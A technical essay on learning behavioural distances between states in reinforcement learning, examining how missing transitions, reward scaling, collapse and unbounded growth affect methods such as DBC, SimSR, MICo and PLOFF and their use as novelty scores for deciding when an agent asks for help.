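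When transitions are missing, a residual of zero does not guarantee correct distances. Zang and colleagues prove in Proposition 4 that if a dataset's recorded states lead to states the dataset does not contain, some learned distance has a residual of 0 on every recorded pair but an error of C > 0 on at least one of those pairs. Fujimoto and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for value functions.

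The encoder may well have processed the "missing" states, because a recorded transition includes its next state, and the encoder turns that state into a vector to compute the target. But if the dataset has no transition out of that state, no target ever corrects its vector. The target for (x,y) depends on the distance between the next states x' and y', and training cannot set a target for that distance if either state has no recorded transition out of it.

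Zang and colleagues give an example with two recorded transitions, both with reward 0. Suppose every reward in the environment is 0, so all true distances are 0. Suppose also that the learned distance is C between the two recorded states and C/γ between their successors. The target for the recorded pair is then 0 + γ · C/γ = C, which equals the learned distance. The residual is therefore 0, but the error is C, which can be as large as we like.

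This learned distance is too large, so it would mostly cause unnecessary questions. A distance that is too small is worse for judging novelty, and the four-state example can produce one. Without the transitions out of t1 and t2, the dataset contains only the steps from s1 to t1 and from s2 to t2, both with reward 0. An encoder that maps all four states to 0 fits this data perfectly, since the target distance between s1 and s2 is 0 + 0.9 · 0 = 0. The true distances are still 9 between s1 and s2 and 10 between t1 and t2. An agent in s2 would therefore treat its record of s1 as a perfect match, even though s2 has value −9 and s1 has value 0.

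The two examples can share the same two recorded transitions, so no algorithm can determine from them which environment it is in. If C = 9 and γ = 0.9, the correct distances are 0 in the all-zero environment and 9 and 10 in the four-state environment, and the wrong distances in each example are the correct ones in the other. Whatever distance an algorithm gives s1 and s2, its errors in the two environments add up to at least 9, so it must be wrong by at least 4.5 in one of them, regardless of network size or training time.

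Unlike encoder B's mistake, this one concerns two states that both have recorded transitions. It may also affect new states, because an encoder that has learned to ignore whatever distinguishes s2 from s1 is likely to ignore the same feature there.

### Whether training finds a wrong solution

Proposition 4 shows that wrong solutions exist, but not that training will reach one. In the four-state example, the standard procedure does reach one. It starts with all distances at 0 and updates only recorded pairs, so the distance between t1 and t2 never changes. The distance between s1 and s2 therefore stays at 0. The convergence proof for MICo doesn't apply here because it requires every pair to keep receiving updates.

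A neural network may do better, because training on other states also changes the vectors of t1 and t2. Suppose this puts them 6 apart, when the correct distance is 10. The next update then moves the distance between s1 and s2 towards 0.9 · 6 = 5.4, leaving an error of 3.6 instead of 9.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove a condition for this kind of improvement in value functions. An update reduces the worst error on the dataset if γ times the worst error in the next-state estimates is smaller than the current worst error. The four-state example, starting from zero, just misses this condition because 0.9 · 10 equals the current error of 9. If the next-state error were 4, the product would be 3.6 and the update would reduce the worst error.

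They argue that generalisation to unseen inputs matters during training here, rather than afterwards as in most of machine learning, because the targets contain estimates for states that the data do not cover. For behavioural distances, the circularity therefore arises during training, since the targets for familiar states depend on how well the encoder already handles states without a recorded continuation.

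The size of this error depends heavily on the training method. Fujimoto and colleagues compared two methods on five simulated robots. Residual minimisation adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation, so it can reduce the training error by moving its estimate for the next state. Fitted Q-evaluation, an iterative method, takes the next-state estimate from an older copy of the network and adjusts only the current estimate. Both methods estimated the value of an expert policy, using data from either the expert or a noisy version of it. These are the results for the halfcheetah robot, with the Bellman error given as a mean square and the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

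| Method | Data | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual minimisation | Expert | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Residual minimisation | Noisiest | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Expert | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Noisiest | 144.04 | 0.25 |

With residual minimisation, the noisy data reduced the Bellman error to about a tenth and raised the value error from 3% to 50%. Anyone watching only the training objective would have thought the model had improved. On the noisiest data, fitted Q-evaluation had 1,600 times the Bellman error of residual minimisation but half the value error. It was also more accurate on every noisy dataset, for all five robots. These simulations are deterministic, so random transitions cannot explain the gap.

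MICo and the version of SimSR used by Zang and colleagues compute their targets with an older copy of the encoder. This makes them closer to fitted Q-evaluation, so its results are probably the better guide to how they behave with missing data. Those results are mildly encouraging, although the value error still rose about eightfold. The training loss of fitted Q-evaluation was no better than the Bellman error at indicating the value error.

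### The test in a physics simulator

Zang and colleagues also measured both gaps for a behavioural distance. They trained an agent in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, until its performance levelled off. The agent's policy and the simulator were both deterministic. They recorded 10,000 transitions with γ = 0.99 and drew random samples of different sizes from them.

To estimate the fixed point for a pair of states, they reset the simulator to each state, ran the policy for 1,000 steps, and used the absolute difference between the two discounted returns, |V(s) − V(s')|, in place of the true distance. The first two columns of results below are mean squares. The last column, calculated from the sampling method, gives the chance that both successors of a random pair also have a transition in the sample.

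| Transitions | Error | Residual | Both successors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2792 | 0.0030 | about 0.01% |
| 500 | 0.2891 | 0.0009 | about 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.2880 | 0.0032 | about 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.2915 | 0.0016 | about 4% |

The error is about 90 to 320 times the residual. Taking square roots converts both into units of distance and reduces the ratio, with typical errors of about 0.53 and typical residuals of 0.03 to 0.06. Zang and colleagues do not report the size of the true distances, so it is hard to tell whether 0.53 is a serious error.

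The gap also does not prove that missing transitions caused it. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the average residual by 100, so residuals of 0.03 to 0.06 at every pair would allow an error of 3 to 6 even with complete data. The measured error is well below that, so the cancellation described earlier could account for all of it.

### Problems with the substitute for the true distance

Zang and colleagues state that the difference in value should equal the fixed point when transitions are deterministic. This is true only in special cases. For two deterministic futures with rewards r0, r1, r2, … and q0, q1, q2, …, the two quantities are:

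difference in value: |(r0 − q0) + γ(r1 − q1) + γ²(r2 − q2) + …|

fixed point: |r0 − q0| + γ|r1 − q1| + γ²|r2 − q2| + …

The difference in value never exceeds the fixed point. The two are equal only if one future's reward is at least as high as the other's at every step. This condition holds for every pair in the four-state example. But suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 now and nothing afterwards, while another gives a reward of 1 at the next step and nothing at any other. With γ = 0.9, both have a value of 0.9. The difference in value is 0, but the behavioural distance is 0.9 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.8.

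Something similar probably happens when a robot runs. Two states at different points in the stride may alternate in earning the higher reward, so the differences cancel in the value but not in the distance. Even a perfect learned distance would therefore show an error in this test. But if the learned distance was below the difference in value, the real error was larger than the reported one. We cannot say whether the figures of 0.28 to 0.29 are too high or too low without knowing how often each case occurred.

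The same simulator runs could have provided the fixed point. When the policy and simulator are deterministic, it is the discounted sum of the absolute differences between the two runs' rewards at each step. Stopping after 1,000 steps barely changes the sum, because 0.99^1000 is about 0.00004.

### Why the error stayed flat

The sample grew twentyfold, but the error did not fall. If the samples were used for training, one explanation is that Zang and colleagues picked individual transitions at random, which breaks the recorded runs into pieces. When 2,000 of 10,000 transitions are sampled, the state that follows a sampled transition has only a 20% chance of having its own transition in the sample, and the chance that both next states in a pair do is about 4%. Yet with γ = 0.99, rewards 100 steps ahead still have a weight of 0.37. Twenty times as much data therefore adds very little of the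 continuous history that the distance depends on.

The flat line may have a simpler explanation. Zang and colleagues call the samples evaluation datasets and do not describe training a new encoder for each size. If they measured the same encoder every time, a larger sample would only estimate the same error more precisely, so we would expect a flat line. The substitute for the true distance may also add a fixed amount of error that more data would not remove.

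A more informative version would train a separate encoder on each dataset and vary how many successors are missing while keeping the number of transitions constant. One dataset could contain intact runs and another the same number of scattered transitions.

### How often successors are missing in practice

Real datasets usually contain whole trajectories, in which the next state of one transition is the starting state of the following one. Only the last state can lack a continuation, and this is not a problem if the task ended there. MuJoCo runs commonly stop at a time limit of 1,000 steps. If every run reaches the limit, one transition in a thousand lacks a recorded continuation.

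The effect reaches further back than this suggests, because the recorded future of a pair ends when the shorter of the two remaining runs ends, and an error k steps ahead is weighted by γ^k. With γ = 0.99 and runs of 1,000 steps, about 18% of the error at the cut-off carries over, on average, to the distance between two randomly drawn states. But the error at the cut-off may be small, because a robot that is still running at step 1,000 looks much as it did at step 500, so the encoder has probably seen similar states with a recorded continuation.

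Missing successors alone probably do not explain the early offline failures. Yang and Nachum trained on short stretches of whole trajectories, where nearly every state has a recorded successor. They also had disappointing results with models that predict the next raw state, even though that state is recorded and computing the target requires no later transition. But one of their better objectives predicts values as well as rewards, so it faces much the same difficulty as a behavioural distance.

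Zang and colleagues do not report how many successors are missing from the benchmark datasets. They argue that offline training makes any error from missing successors worse, because the encoder is frozen before the policy starts to learn, so later experience cannot correct it. They also blame badly scaled rewards, which can cause problems even when no transitions are missing.

Whole trajectories do lack the results of actions the policy did not take. Most recorded states have data for only one action. Whether this matters depends on which behavioural distance the agent is trying to learn.

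### Sampling noise and missing coverage

More data reduces sampling noise but may never supply a missing transition, as with the unseen state u. Results on how many samples are needed to estimate a metric show the difference between these two problems.

Tao and colleagues define a bisimulation metric between the states of two environments. One of these can be the true environment and the other a model estimated from data. If both have the same states, they prove that the distance between the two versions of any state is at most

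1/(1 − γ) · max over s and a of { |R1(s,a) − R2(s,a)| + γR/(1 − γ) · TV(s,a) }

R1 and R2 are the two reward functions, and R is the largest difference in reward between any state of one environment and any state of the other under the same action. TV is the total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn the estimated next-state distribution into the true one. Applying the triangle inequality twice shows that the estimated distance between any two states differs from the true distance by at most twice this bound.

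With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and rewards known exactly, the error bound is 2 · 10 · 9 · TV = 180 · TV, on a scale where the largest distance is 10. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 therefore requires a TV of at most 1/180. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. The standard error of the estimated probability after n visits is 0.5/√n, which falls to 1/180 at n = 8,100. Every combination of state and action would need an estimate this accurate. The bound is pessimistic, and actual errors may be much smaller, but the bound does shrink steadily as data accumulate.

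For an action with no records, the only limit on TV is its maximum of 1. The bound is then 180, which is useless when no distance can exceed 10. Since the formula takes the maximum over all states and actions, one state-action pair with no records makes the whole guarantee useless, even with a million samples of every other pair. Tao and colleagues also derive an explicit number of samples for a chosen accuracy, whereas earlier work by Ferns and colleagues gave only an asymptotic result.

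States in a robot task are continuous, so the same state almost never occurs twice. Counting visits is therefore pointless, and the encoder has to pool information from states it places close together. It can do this well only if its distances are already roughly right.

For the behaviour policy's own distance, more data would eventually fill in the missing transitions, at least in a small finite system, because Proposition 4 applies only to missing states that the policy can reach. In the four-state example, recordings one step longer would have included the rewards of t1 and t2 and ruled out a distance of 0.

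The original metric also depends on actions that the behaviour policy never takes. In the looping system from earlier, a policy that always takes action a in state s and action b in state t soon produces every transition that its own distance of 0 depends on. But the original metric's distance of 10K also depends on the reward for taking action a in t, and another million recorded steps of this policy would not include it.

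## How encoders, reward models and dynamics models treat unseen states

A learned distance depends on estimates for states outside the recorded data. The encoder maps an image to a vector. Many methods add a dynamics model, which predicts the next vector, and some add a reward model, which predicts the reward. All of these networks produce an output for an unseen state, with no sign that it is an extrapolation.

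### Where each network enters the loss

The four-step training procedure outlined earlier comes from a method called Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC, by Zhang, McAllister and colleagues. For two recorded transitions i and j, its loss is

J = ( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ · W₂(P̂(z̄_i, a_i), P̂(z̄_j, a_j)) )²

Here z_i is the encoder's vector for state i, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences between coordinates. P̂ is the dynamics model, which takes a vector and the recorded action and returns a Gaussian distribution over the next vector. W₂ is the Gaussian form of the Wasserstein distance, computed from the differences in mean and spread. The bar over z means that this step treats the vector as a constant, so it adjusts only the distance on the left, not the target.

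The loss uses the encoder to produce both the distance that training corrects and the vectors that the dynamics model starts from. The dynamics model supplies everything the target contains about the future. The rewards come from the records, so this loss has no reward model. Other methods do use one. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026), for example, replaces the recorded difference in reward with a predicted one.

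DBC updates the policy, the encoder and the dynamics model in turn because Zhang, McAllister and colleagues found a single combined loss less stable. The dynamics model learns to predict the encoder's vector for the recorded next state. The encoder and the dynamics model each have a training target that changes whenever the other is updated, so only the recorded rewards stay fixed.

### An unseen state passed through all three

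The novelty score needs only the encoder, but an agent that also has a reward model and a dynamics model could try to check it. The agent would predict the reward and the next vector for the new state u, use them to compute a one-step update of the distance from u to a recorded state, and compare the result with the encoder's distance. The difference estimates the bisimulation residual for a pair that no record covers.

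Encoder B from the earlier example passes this check. It maps u to 0, the same vector as s1 and t1, although u loops forever with a reward of −5. Suppose the reward and dynamics models both take the encoder's vectors as input, as DBC's dynamics model does. They have learned from s1 and t1 that the vector 0 earns a reward of 0 and leads to the vector 0, so they predict the same for u. The updated distance between u and s1 is then 0 + 0.9 · 0 = 0, which matches the encoder's distance, but the true distance is 50. The encoder passes because the reward and dynamics models receive u only as the encoder's vector, which is identical to that of s1.

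A reward model that takes the image directly as input could do better, because the image of u may still differ from that of s1. But it was trained only on rewards between −1 and 0. If its output layer is limited to that range, it cannot predict −5, and even without that limit, nothing in the data would train it to do so.

Encoder A correctly places u at 50 but fails the same check. Suppose the reward and dynamics models interpolate linearly between their training vectors and stay constant beyond the last one. They then predict t2's reward of −1 for u, and a successor at 10, t2's own position. The updated distance between u and t2 is 0, while the encoder's distance is the correct 40. If the reward model instead extended its last line segment, from 0 at s2 to −1 at t2, it would predict a reward of −41 for u. A mismatch like this is a decent reason to ask for help, though it doesn't show which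 network is wrong. Encoder B shows that a match is much weaker evidence.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, derived a bound on how far such errors can distort the value of a state. Suppose we merge states whose vectors are at most 2ε apart and treat each group as a single state. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the usual weights of 1 and γ, the value of a state differs from the value of its group by at most

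1/(1 − γ) · ( 2ε + E_φ + 2·E_r/(1 − γ) + 2γ·E_P/(1 − γ) )

E_φ is the encoder's error in fitting the distances that the learned models imply, E_r is the reward model's error, and E_P is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true next states. With γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies the encoder's error by 10, the dynamics error by 180 and the reward error by 200. Values lie between 0 and 10 here, so a reward error of 0.05 makes the guarantee useless. The bound is pessimistic, but its main problem for judging novelty is that each error is the worst over all states. A badly wrong reward prediction at one unseen state therefore makes E_r large, even if the model predicts well on the records.

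### SimSR with and without a dynamics model

SimSR comes in two versions. The basic version gets the next vector by encoding the recorded next observation, while the full version predicts it with an ensemble of Gaussian dynamics models. In the SimSR paper, Zang and colleagues describe the basic version as easier to implement but liable to carry redundant information, and the full version as more compact and more sample-efficient.

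In Zang and colleagues' 2023 experiments on offline data, the version without a dynamics model performed better and was more stable when the input was the robot's physical state. With camera images, the dynamics model helped, and MICo often did very badly without one.

When transitions are missing, the basic version has the advantage of computing its target from an observation that really occurred, although the encoder's vector for that observation may still be wrong if no recorded transition leads out of that state. The full version uses a predicted next vector, but unlike the basic version, it can predict the result of an action that nobody recorded.

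Such a prediction will often look familiar, because the model has only learned to output vectors of recorded states. For example, if a car's records all come from dry roads and the encoder gives an icy road nearly the same vector as a dry one, the dynamics model will predict that braking stops the car as usual. It may make the same prediction even if the encoder separates the two roads, since no record shows the car sliding.

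### Collapse when rewards are sparse

Rewards are sparse when nearly all of them are zero, as in a game that gives points only at the end of a level. Suppose every recorded reward is 0 and the encoder maps all states to one vector. The distance on the left of DBC's loss is then 0, the reward difference is 0, and the last term is also 0 if the dynamics model always predicts this vector. The dynamics model's training error is 0 too, so complete collapse minimises both losses.

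Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong relate the average distance to the average difference in reward. Write c_r for the weight on the reward difference and c_k for the weight on the next-state distance, which are 1 and γ in most of the formulas so far. If transitions are deterministic and we draw pairs of states from the policy's long-run distribution, the next pair has the same distribution as the current one. Averaging the update over all pairs gives

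average distance = c_r · (average reward difference) + c_k · (average distance)

and so the average distance is c_r/(1 − c_k) times the average reward difference. Suppose a reward of 1 occurs in one state out of 100, with 0 everywhere else. Two random states then differ in reward with a probability of 2 · 0.01 · 0.99, or about 0.02. With c_r = 1 and c_k = 0.99, the average distance is about 2, on a scale that runs to 100. If half of the states gave the reward, it would be 50.

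With an on-policy distance, collapse can even be correct. If the behaviour policy never reaches a reward, every state has the same future rewards under that policy, and the fixed point is 0 for every pair. For example, if a robot is rewarded only for pressing a hidden button and never finds it in the recordings, the correct on-policy distance between standing beside the button and standing across the room is 0. The original metric would separate these two recorded positions, but computing it requires a button press, which the recordings don't contain. An encoder that learns to ignore every difference in these recordings may also give the top of an unfamiliar staircase the same vector as the middle of the room.

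SimSR argues that the cosine distance prevents collapse because, at the fixed point, two observations share a vector only if they have the same value. But the cosine distance also permits a constant encoder, which puts every pair at distance 0. The argument therefore applies only to an encoder that has already reached the fixed point on all pairs, including unseen ones.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong propose two ways to keep information in the vectors when rewards are sparse:

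- An intrinsic reward is a bonus for reaching states that the dynamics model predicted badly. It encourages exploration and creates reward differences where the task provides none.
- An inverse dynamics model predicts which action led from one state to the next, using only the two vectors. The encoder must therefore keep whatever the agent's actions change.

Prediction-error bonuses and inverse dynamics both have drawbacks for judging novelty offline. A fixed dataset allows no exploration, and the bonus fades as the dynamics model improves. Until then, it can push two states with the same future apart because one is harder to predict. The car's actions don't change a traffic light's colour, so inverse dynamics doesn't train the encoder to keep it, even though it is one of the details that matter most.

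*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* presents a theorem that predicted rewards keep the average distance above zero even when all true rewards are 0. The theorem assumes that the reward model's predictions equal the true reward plus noise with positive variance. This noise separates states without adding any information about them, so preventing collapse in this sense is a fairly weak guarantee. For example, if the reward difference is the gap between two predictions with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 0.1, two states with identical futures would be about 1.13 apart for γ = 0.9.

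### The largest possible distance

With general weights, the update is

G(x,y) = c_r · |r(x) − r(y)| + c_k · E[G(x',y')]

where x' and y' are the next states. Let M be the largest distance at the fixed point. The reward term is at most c_r · (R_max − R_min), and the expected distance between next states is at most M, so

M ≤ c_r · (R_max − R_min) + c_k · M

Rearranging gives the bound

M ≤ c_r · (R_max − R_min) / (1 − c_k)

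In the four-state example, the bound is 1 · 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, exactly the distance between t1 and t2. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, it rises to 100. Zang and colleagues base their case for reward scaling on this bound, but Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had already proved it to deal with the opposite of collapse.

### Unbounded growth

The bound holds for the exact distance, but an encoder in training can exceed it. Each update multiplies the distance between next states by γ, which normally keeps distances finite. With a learned dynamics model, that distance is a prediction. If γ = 0.99 and the model consistently places next vectors 2% further apart than the encoder does, each full update multiplies distances by 0.99 · 1.02, or about 1.01. After 100 updates they are 2.65 times as large, even without any difference in reward. The dynamics model learns to predict the stretched vectors,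 and the growth can continue indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, any steady overshoot above about 1% causes this growth. If the weight on the next-state distance were 0.5, the model would have to more than double the distances to cause it.

Another mismatch in DBC is that it measures distances between encoded states by summing the absolute differences across coordinates, while its Wasserstein formula uses straight-line distance. If two vectors differ equally in 16 coordinates, the summed distance is four times the straight-line distance. This mismatch makes the targets too small. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that such mismatches violate the conditions under which earlier work proved that a unique metric exists.

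To prevent growth, they keep both the encoder's output and the dynamics model's predictions inside a ball whose diameter equals the bound, pulling any vector that falls outside back to the surface. They prove that a unique, bounded distance exists if the state space is compact (roughly, bounded and without missing edges) and the predictions stay within a closed part of it.

They tested this on Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They made rewards sparse by shrinking the range of rewarded angles to 1% of its usual size, and in some runs they added random numbers to the state as distractions. DBC's vectors grew out of control, and it performed poorly even without distractions. A standard agent with no behavioural distance solved the task without distractions but failed when there were many. The constrained version with intrinsic rewards solved it in both cases.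 In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, no method made progress without intrinsic rewards. DBC with intrinsic rewards was unstable and succeeded only when the constraint was added.

These results, averaged over ten random seeds, are good evidence that both problems occur in practice. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists them as weaknesses of DBC. But a ball only limits how far apart vectors can be, and Encoder B easily satisfies the constraint.

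### Reward scaling

A cosine distance is bounded, but its maximum of 2 is far below the 100 that the exact distance can reach with γ = 0.99. A reward gap that persists forever produces a distance 100 times its size, so any persistent gap above 0.02 has a target that the cosine distance cannot reach. Gaps of 0.03 and 1 therefore both push two vectors towards opposite directions, and the learned distance cannot distinguish them.

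Setting c_r to 0.01 lowers the bound to 1. In 2023, Zang and colleagues recommended c_r = 1 − γ together with min-max normalisation, which subtracts the lowest recorded reward from every reward and divides by the recorded range. They give the maximum cosine distance as 1, which would be right if no vector had negative coordinates. Even without that restriction, 1 is a sensible target, because three vectors cannot all be more than 1.5 apart, and the average distance between pairs in a very large set cannot exceed about 1.

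Making c_r smaller than necessary can weaken the guarantee on value accuracy. Zang and colleagues prove a bound on the error in value after merging nearby states, which includes the error of the learned distance divided by c_r · (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this division multiplies the distance error by 100 when c_r = 1 and by 10,000 when c_r = 0.01. A smaller c_r does no harm if the distance error shrinks in proportion to the distances, but a network's errors may not, so they advise using the largest c_r for which the distances still fit.

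Their experiments support scaling for SimSR. On a halfcheetah dataset, with three seeds, they tracked the effective dimension, which measures how many independent directions the vectors use. Without scaling, it fell substantially and became increasingly unstable during training. The targets also stayed above the learned distances throughout, as expected if the learned distances cannot reach them.

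Zang and colleagues then trained encoders on 12 datasets from three simulated robots, froze them, and trained a policy on the output. SimSR without scaling almost failed on every dataset. Scaling alone repaired this failure, which the cosine distance had caused, but SimSR then did only about as well as the same offline learning method with no pretrained encoder and no behavioural distance. The researchers also varied the normalisation and tried c_r values of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 on six datasets, and the recommended combination did best on most of the six.

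Scaling had the opposite effect on MICo. It sharply reduced performance in tests on six datasets, and Zang and colleagues left the scaled version out of their main comparison. MICo's distance includes the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle between them, so it has no fixed maximum and doesn't need scaling. Zang and colleagues don't establish why scaling does so much harm. One plausible reason is that making all targets 100 times smaller makes the squared loss 10,000 times smaller, which leaves a weak training signal.

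### Weights that change during training

Fixed weights have to be chosen in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead let the training process adjust them, on the grounds that the relative importance of immediate and future differences varies between tasks and over time. Their target is

(1 − c) · |reward difference| + c · (distance between next states)

The weight c starts at 0.5. In each round, one step updates the encoder with c held constant, and another updates c with the encoder held constant. Both steps reduce the squared gap between the distance and its target. For any fixed c, the bound derived above becomes (1 − c)/(1 − c) times the reward range, so the distance never exceeds that range.

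They added these weights to MICo and SimSR, along with an encoder for state-action pairs and the revised reward difference described earlier. All agents built on DrQ-v2, an existing reinforcement learning method, and learned online from camera images. The scores below are average returns over three seeds, or six for DrQ-v2, on four of the nine control tasks.

| Task | DrQ-v2 alone | MICo | Revised MICo | SimSR | Revised SimSR |
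|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 691 | 483 | 791 | 767 | 848 |
| Reacher Hard | 572 | 307 | 963 | 95 | 857 |
| Quadruped Walk | 680 | 249 | 652 | 575 | 786 |
| Reach Duplo | 206 | 192 | 217 | 91 | 212 |

The original MICo and SimSR each did worse than DrQ-v2 alone on seven of the nine tasks. The revised MICo beat DrQ-v2 alone on eight, and the revised SimSR did so on all nine. Some scores varied a lot between runs. For example, the revised MICo scored 652 on Quadruped Walk, with a reported spread of 234.

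The adaptive weights account for only part of this. On three tasks, adding either the weights or the state-action encoder improved both methods, and removing either from the full version usually hurt performance. The weight c rose until it levelled off in every task with MICo, but with SimSR it rose in some tasks, fell in others, and sometimes fell before rising. This supports the view that no single fixed weight is best, at least online.

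I'd be cautious about using this approach to judge novelty from a fixed dataset. Training sets c to make the targets easier to match, which doesn't necessarily make the distances more accurate. If a cosine encoder maps everything to one vector, the loss approaches 0 as c approaches 1, because the reward differences then have almost no weight. The good scores suggest this didn't happen in the tasks tested. Once c falls below γ, the distance no longer guarantees an upper limit on the difference in value.

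### Effects on the novelty threshold

Multiplying all distances by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so the threshold only has to be multiplied by that factor too. In the four-state example, c_r = 0.1 turns distances of 10, 9 and 1 into 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A threshold of 2 would then never trigger a request for help, but a threshold of 0.2 would give the same decisions as 2 did before. A threshold set from the scores of held-out familiar states would adjust automatically.

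Adaptive weights change a state's novelty score relative to the largest distance, not just the scale. Suppose again that the dataset contains only s1 and t1, and that the agent knows the true distances and meets s2. With weights 1 − c and c, the novelty score of s2 is c, while the largest distance in the system stays at 1. If the threshold is 0.7, the agent asks for help when c is 0.9 but not when c is 0.5. The threshold should therefore be set after c has stopped changing.

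Collapse is worse than growth because it destroys the ranking of states by novelty. When familiar and unfamiliar states all score close to 0, lowering the threshold mostly adds unnecessary questions. If distances grow instead, a fixed threshold soon flags familiar states too. Raising the threshold fixes this if all distances grow by the same factor, but a state that the encoder has mapped to the same point as a recorded one stays at 0 however much the other distances grow.

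Min-max normalisation also depends on which rewards were recorded. If the recorded rewards run from −1 to 0, they become 0 to 1, but the reward of −5 in state u becomes −4. With γ = 0.9 and c_r = 0.1, the true distance from u to its nearest recorded state, t2, is then 4, twice the maximum cosine distance. The agent would still ask for help if the encoder gave u that maximum distance, but normalisation does not make the encoder do so.

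The usual checks on an encoder don't detect missed novelty either. Encoders A and B have the same effective dimension, average distance and residual on the records. None of these measures shows collapse in either encoder, yet B still misses u. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding details that seem irrelevant to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in unseen situations.

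## Measuring distance to a dataset with a metric learned from it

Dadashi and colleagues built PLOFF (Pseudometric Learning Offline RL) around the bonus, mentioned earlier, for staying near the data. It learns a behavioural distance from a dataset of recorded transitions, then uses that distance to measure how far a policy's actions are from the transitions in the same dataset.

### Random next actions

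PLOFF compares state-action pairs. Suppose that taking action a1 in state s1 always leads to s1', and taking a2 in s2 always leads to s2'. The update is

F(d)(s1,a1; s2,a2) = |r(s1,a1) − r(s2,a2)| + γ · E[d(s1',u; s2',u)]

where u is an action drawn uniformly at random from all possible actions, and both next states get the same u. Two pairs are close if they earn the same reward now and would keep earning similar rewards under the same random sequence of actions. Dadashi and colleagues avoid the maximum over actions in the original metric because it can be too pessimistic, is hard to estimate when actions are continuous, and can make training unstable. They prove that repeated updates converge to a unique fixed point in deterministic environments. With random transitions, the version that learns from samples does not converge to that fixed point.

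The random actions make this distance stricter than an on-policy one. In the looping system from earlier with K = 1, action a earns 1 in state s and 0 in state t, while action b does the reverse. If the same action is taken in both states, their rewards differ by 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the distance between (s,a) and (t,a) is 10. The pairs (s,a) and (t,b) both earn 1 at first, but they are 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9 apart. The on-policy distance between s and t was 0 under the policy that does well in both. PLOFF's distance is more useful to an agent whose policy differs from the behaviour policy, but learning it correctly requires information about actions that the behaviour policy may never have tried.

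### Two pairs of networks and a lookup

One network, Φ, encodes state-action pairs, and another, Ψ, encodes states. Each comes as a pair of identical copies, one for each of the two items in a comparison, and the learned distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. The losses are:

for Φ: ( ‖Φ(s1,a1) − Φ(s2,a2)‖ − |r1 − r2| − γ · ‖Ψ(s1') − Ψ(s2')‖ )²

for Ψ: ( ‖Ψ(s1) − Ψ(s2)‖ − average over u of ‖Φ(s1,u) − Φ(s2,u)‖ )²

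Φ learns from the recorded rewards and from Ψ's distance between the next states. Ψ learns only from Φ, by averaging Φ's distances over 256 random actions.

Once both networks are trained, PLOFF needs the distance from a proposed action to the nearest record. Searching a million or more transitions at every training step would be too slow, so PLOFF uses Ψ to list in advance the 50 recorded states nearest to each recorded state. The score of an action a in state s is the smallest Φ distance from (s,a) to any recorded pair whose state is on the list for s.

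These lists exist only for recorded states, which is enough for training the policy because training evaluates new actions in recorded states. An agent that reached a new state would have to encode it with Ψ and search the dataset again. Dadashi and colleagues did not test how well that works.

### What the bonus does to a wrong distance

The bonus for an action is

b(s,a) = Q(s,a) · exp(−β · d)

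Here d is the distance to the nearest record on the list, and Q(s,a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The method rescales all recorded rewards to between 0 and 1 and uses γ = 0.9 for the distance, so the true distance cannot exceed 10. With β = 0.5, the bonus shrinks as follows.

| Distance d | Share of the bonus kept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
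| 1 | 60.7% |
| 2 | 36.8% |
| 4 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 0.7% |

An action at a true distance of 4 should keep 13.5% of its bonus, but it keeps the whole bonus if the network has wrongly learned a distance of 0.

The policy maximises Q plus a multiple of the bonus, and for the locomotion tasks that multiple is 5. This multiplies an action's estimated value by 1 + 5 · exp(−0.5d), which is 6 at distance 0 and about 1.68 at distance 4. An action at distance 4 therefore needs about 3.6 times the estimated value of a recorded action for the policy to prefer it, while an unrecorded action with a learned distance of 0 needs only a slightly higher value.

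Dadashi and colleagues chose these settings by comparing how well the resulting policies performed on the tasks, which an agent with only recorded data could not do. The best β was the largest of the three they tried. With the smallest, β = 0.1, an action at distance 4 would have kept 67% of its bonus.

### Where the circularity enters

The convergence proof for sampled updates assumes that every pair of state-action pairs is sampled with at least some fixed positive probability. A fixed dataset of continuous actions cannot meet this condition, because it usually contains only one action for each recorded state. The loss for Ψ still evaluates Φ at random actions in those states. At most of these points there is no recorded reward to correct Φ, so its uncorrected estimates become targets for Ψ, whose output then becomes part of the target for Φ.

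In the looping system, the learned distance can be wrong even when both losses are zero. Suppose the dataset contains only action a in s and action b in t, both with a reward of 1. Let Φ map all four state-action pairs to one vector, and let Ψ map both states to one vector. Both losses are then zero, although the true distance between the two recorded pairs is 9. Now suppose the policy might choose action a in t, which has a reward of 0. The nearest recorded pair is (t,b), at a true distance of 1, because the two actions' rewards differ by 1 and both actions lead back to t. The true distance would reduce the bonus to 61% of its full value, but the learned distance of 0 doesn't reduce it at all.

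As in the four-state example, exact updates starting from zero would never leave this solution, though a neural network might reach a better one by generalising between actions.

Dadashi and colleagues acknowledge that their design seems to share the weaknesses of naive offline methods, because it estimates quantities that may be absent from the data. They argue that the distances are unlikely to diverge because training minimises a positive quantity, and that learning a distance is therefore more stable than learning an optimal policy.

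When an agent learns values offline, its policy picks the actions with the highest estimates, so overestimates enter later targets. PLOFF instead uses random next actions while learning the distance, which avoids favouring the largest errors.

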